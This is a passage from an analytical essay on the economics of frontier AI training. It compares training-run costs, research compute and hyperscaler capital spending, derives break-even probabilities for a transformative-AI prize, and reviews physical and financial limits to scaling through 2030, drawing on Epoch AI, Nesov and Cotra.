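After Anthropic's statement, Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of training hardware on the forum LessWrong, lowered a guess for the compute in Anthropic's next large pretraining run from 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP to about 1.5 × 10²⁷, in a reply to backslashN. The new guess is lower partly because it assumes more precise arithmetic, which chips perform more slowly. At Grok 4's price per operation, the run would cost about $1.5 billion. Anthropic has postponed it from November to January. *Amodei Declares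 That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted better security and alignment first.

### Final runs, research and data centres

AI companies spend most of their research compute on work other than final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took 10% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. The shares were 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released.

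These shares imply that total research compute costs four to ten times as much as the final runs. Cotra's range for a whole project was two to ten times the cost of its final run. But Denain and Wu leave out salaries and add together all the models a company released in a year, so the multiple for any single run would be higher.

OpenAI could already have done a much larger training run than Grok 4's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the company was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. That capacity could have supplied Grok 4's chip-hours in six days. Half of it, running for 100 days, could have supplied more than eight times as many chip-hours, at a cost of about $4 billion.

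Data centres cost far more than either training or research. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the capital spending that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan for 2026 and gets $720 billion to $740 billion. The table compares each kind of spending with 1% of US GDP, which is about $305 billion on the GDP figure Epoch AI used in 2025.

| Spending | Amount | Relative to 1% of US GDP |
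|---|---|---|
| Grok 4's final run | $0.49 billion | 0.2% |
| OpenAI's research compute, 2025 | $9 billion | 3% |
| OpenAI's planned compute, 2026 | $50 billion | 16% |
| Four companies' capital spending, 2026 | $730 billion | 240% |

Cotra's cap applies to the final run in the first row, and that run would have to cost about 600 times as much to reach the cap. She also allowed a whole project to spend the same 1% every year. The closest match to that yearly allowance is OpenAI's total compute budget, which is about a sixth as large.

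The $730 billion is split among four rival companies, and some of it has little to do with AI. In the third quarter, for example, about $28 billion of Amazon's $79 billion went to parts of the business outside its cloud division. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Even the full $730 billion is only about 3% of what GATE's planner would have invested.

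### The beliefs that would justify the spending

Under the stopping rule, spending S to pursue a prize worth V breaks even if the probability of winning it is S/V. The table uses three prizes from earlier sections: $300 billion (1% of the first year's extra growth), $10 trillion (the standard prize), and $100 trillion (about a year of world output).

| Outlay | $300 billion prize | $10 trillion prize | $100 trillion prize |
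|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4's run, $0.49 billion | 0.16% | 0.005% | 0.0005% |
| A run ten times as expensive | 1.6% | 0.05% | 0.005% |
| OpenAI's compute in 2026, $50 billion | 17% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| The same, if sales cover 90% | 1.7% | 0.05% | 0.005% |
| Four companies' capital spending, $730 billion | Cannot break even | 7% | 0.7% |
| The same, if sales cover 90% | 24% | 0.7% | 0.07% |

The forecast that OpenAI would burn $45 billion in cash already subtracts its revenue, so OpenAI is much closer to the row without sales than to the row where sales cover 90%. Spending a net $45 billion to pursue a $10 trillion prize breaks even if the probability of winning it is 0.45%.

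At recent rates of progress, developers increase effective compute about tenfold each year. The superforecasters seemed to give each tenfold increase a chance of about 0.5%, and every other forecaster in the earlier comparison gave it at least 5%. OpenAI's budget is therefore consistent with almost any of these forecasts if the prize is $10 trillion. Justifying the budget with a $300 billion prize would require a probability of about 15%.

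The spending also has ordinary explanations, such as growth in cloud computing. Revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew by 48% in a year to $33.2 billion in the third quarter, according to InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026). Amazon told investors that its cloud division could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Fitzgerald, who counts mentions of superintelligence, found none in Amazon's or Google's results.

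If AI disappoints, the companies would still keep some of the value of what they bought. About 65% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure goes on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. The rest goes on data centres, which last longer. If the other three companies spend in the same proportions and the buildings last 20 years, the assets bought with the $730 billion would lose about $90 billion of book value a year. But the chips would lose value faster if demand collapsed, because their owners would all be trying to rent them out at once.

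Competition also lowers the break-even probability. InternetUA reports that AI has begun competing with the technology companies' older sources of income. A company with a profitable search or advertising business may rationally spend on AI even if it expects the investment itself to lose money, because it would otherwise lose the old business.

Borrowing and leasing can make a company's stake smaller than the total cost. Meta has agreed to invest 20% of the $41 billion expected cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, and will pay rent on them later. If Meta could abandon those leases without penalty, its stake would be about $8 billion, and its break-even probability would be a fifth of what it would be if Meta bore the full cost. However, the leases will bind it to some extent.

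Decisions not to spend are just as hard to interpret. A training run ten times as expensive as Grok 4's would break even at a 0.05% chance of winning $10 trillion, and OpenAI could apparently have afforded one. It very probably didn't buy one because it expected experiments, or a cheaper run a year later, to be better value. Its decision is therefore weak evidence that it put the chance of winning below 0.05%.

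### How many steps are physically possible

Epoch AI concluded in 2024 that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030. That is 2.6 orders of magnitude more compute than was used to train Grok 4.

| Limit | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) | Tenfold steps above Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | 1.3 to 2.8 |
| Power across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 1.6 to 3.6 |
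| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 2.3 to 4.0 |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 2.1 to 5.6 |
| Delays within the run | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | 3.8 to 5.3 |

The last limit exists because each update to a model's parameters takes a minimum amount of time, and processing more data per update helps only up to a point. Epoch AI expects power to run short first. It starts from Meta's Llama 3.1, which took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 5,000 times larger. More efficient chips would reduce the power needed fourfold, less precise arithmetic twofold and a longer run threefold, so the power needed would rise about 200-fold, to roughly 6 gigawatts.

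By November 2026, the largest AI data centres were approaching one gigawatt, according to Epoch AI (2026). If nobody has secretly trained a model with more compute than Grok 4, training compute must grow about 4.5-fold a year for four years to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030. Growth has averaged fivefold a year since 2020, so this is possible, but developers would have to start using much more of their hardware for single runs.

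Epoch AI estimates that a national project could reach the same size by the end of 2027 if it spent $244 billion a year for three years, the same share of GDP as NASA spent at the peak of the Apollo programme. The project would use about 27 million H100-equivalents and 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average consumption. Money and chips no longer look like the main obstacle, since the four technology companies are spending three times that annual amount in 2026, and the world already had about 20 million H100-equivalents when Epoch AI counted them for its study of the leading labs.

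The deadline is a bigger problem, because a national project starting now would have about a year to prepare a run 400 times larger than any known one. Epoch AI warned that such a large increase would require smaller test runs along the way, and that these take time regardless of funding.

### Nesov's slowdown

Nesov (2025) argues in *Slowdown After 2028* that money will become the limit on training compute before the end of the decade. Nesov uses the cost of building a whole training system, which is about ten times the cost of one run because a run occupies the system for only a few months of its life.

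| Year | Training system | Cost to build | Run it allows (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100 chips | Not given | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100 chips | $4–5 billion | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips | $22–28 billion | 4 × 10²⁷ |
| 2028 | Projection | $140 billion | 5 × 10²⁸ |
| 2030 | Projection | $770 billion | Not given |

Between 2022 and 2026, the speed of the largest system rises about 3.55-fold a year, mostly because spending rises 2.35-fold a year. Nesov considers spending $140 billion borderline plausible and $770 billion out of reach unless AI has already become a transformative commercial success. Once spending levels off, compute grows only as fast as chips improve, about 1.4-fold a year, which is 3.7 times slower on a logarithmic scale. At that rate, repeating the 2,000-fold increase from 2022 to 2028 would take another 22 years.

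Slower growth in compute lowers the chance of success per year even if the chance per order of magnitude stays the same. Suppose each order of magnitude has a 5% chance of success. If compute grows 3.55-fold a year, it covers 0.55 orders of magnitude, for a chance of about 2.8% a year. If it grows 1.4-fold, it covers 0.15, for a chance of about 0.7%.

Including algorithmic progress makes the drop smaller.

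| What drives progress | Chance per year before the slowdown | Chance per year after |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute alone | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| Compute, plus algorithms improving threefold a year | 5.1% | 3.1% |
| The same, but algorithms slow to half their former pace | 5.1% | 1.9% |

The last row is plausible because better algorithms depend on experiments. One commenter on Nesov's post guessed that if companies stopped adding computers and staff, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to slow to half its pace. They therefore expected a slowdown in compute by 2029 to become obvious only in 2031 or 2032.

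Another commenter started from chip production instead of budgets and estimated that compute would still grow 1.56-fold a year after the slowdown. That would make growth 2.8 times slower than before, rather than 3.7 times. Chipmakers' profit margins might also shrink once demand stops rising so fast. Nesov replied that removing those margins would cut a system's cost by at most 60%, a one-off gain worth less than three of the 22 years.

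Epoch AI finds that longer runs supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and that this growth could also slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Training text is running short too. By Nesov's figures, a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need 1,400 trillion tokens to use its compute most efficiently, but the largest datasets that developers had disclosed contained about 40 trillion. Reusing text about five times works nearly as well as new text, but that still leaves a large gap. If repeated or lower-quality data makes a step less useful, the chance per step also falls.

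### The projections against the record

Nesov's forecast for 2026 was much more accurate about hardware than about training runs. Data centres approaching a gigawatt are about the size Nesov predicted. But the largest known run is still about an eighth of the 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP that such a system would allow, and Nesov now expects only 1.5 × 10²⁷ for Anthropic's next run. Known runs therefore stopped growing at the projected pace well before funding ran out. Progress in AI capabilities sped up over the same period, so a slowdown in pretraining poorly predicts the chance of success per year when other sources of progress are strong.

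The accuracy of an earlier forecast by Amodei depends on whether he meant the cost of a single training run or of the hardware. Nesov (2024), in *Musings on LLM Scale (Jul 2024)*, quotes him as saying that training then cost $100 million, that models already in training cost more like $1 billion, and that costs of $10 billion or $100 billion would follow in 2025 to 2027. Nobody is known to have paid $10 billion for one run. Nesov treated the figures as hardware costs when he converted them into chips. On that reading, systems costing more than $10 billion arrived on time, but 2027 still looks too early for a $100 billion system.

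### Where finance sets the limit

With a $10 trillion prize and a 5% chance per step, the stopping rule allows any run costing less than $500 billion, but a company would run out of financing much earlier. A system currently costs about ten times as much as the training run it is needed for. A $5 billion run therefore needs a system costing about $50 billion, which the largest companies can afford. A $50 billion run needs a $500 billion system, which is almost three years of capital spending for the average company in Fitzgerald's table. Cheaper chips would help over time, but at today's prices a company could pay for one tenfold step beyond Grok 4 and would struggle to finance a second.

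Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' combined free cash flow (what remains after running costs and capital spending) fell to $62 billion over the latest 12 months, from $209 billion a year earlier. Free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta in the third quarter. InternetUA reports that technology companies increasingly pay for AI by borrowing and issuing shares.

Investors became less willing to accept this in the autumn of 2026. Alphabet lost almost $500 billion of market value after reporting its third-quarter results, and Meta's shares fell about 10% after it reported its own. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq Composite index dropped 5.5% on 5 November, its worst day of the sell-off. In late November, Reuters reported that the Bank of England had warned that AI borrowing was adding to financial risks, with the largest cloud companies on course to issue more than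 $300 billion of bonds during the year.

Falling share prices also reduce the amount companies can borrow. If the limit is 10% to 50% of market value, as Cotra guessed, Alphabet's loss lowered its borrowing limit by $50 billion to $250 billion. If the company had no other room to borrow, that reduction would rule out a system of the size Nesov projected for 2028.

So far, these companies have not announced large cuts in response to the market fall. Microsoft lowered its 2026 plan by $5 billion in October, to $170 billion, because suppliers were late delivering capacity. Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion. The combined plan was still at least $80 billion higher than in January, and Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027. Google alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, so even a company that wanted to cut back would need time.

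The financial limit matters most to developers who think transformative AI is close. At a 0.5% chance per step, the stopping rule's limit is $50 billion, roughly where financing becomes difficult anyway. A developer that believed the chance was 5% and wanted to spend up to the rule's limit would need a government or a group of companies to share the cost.
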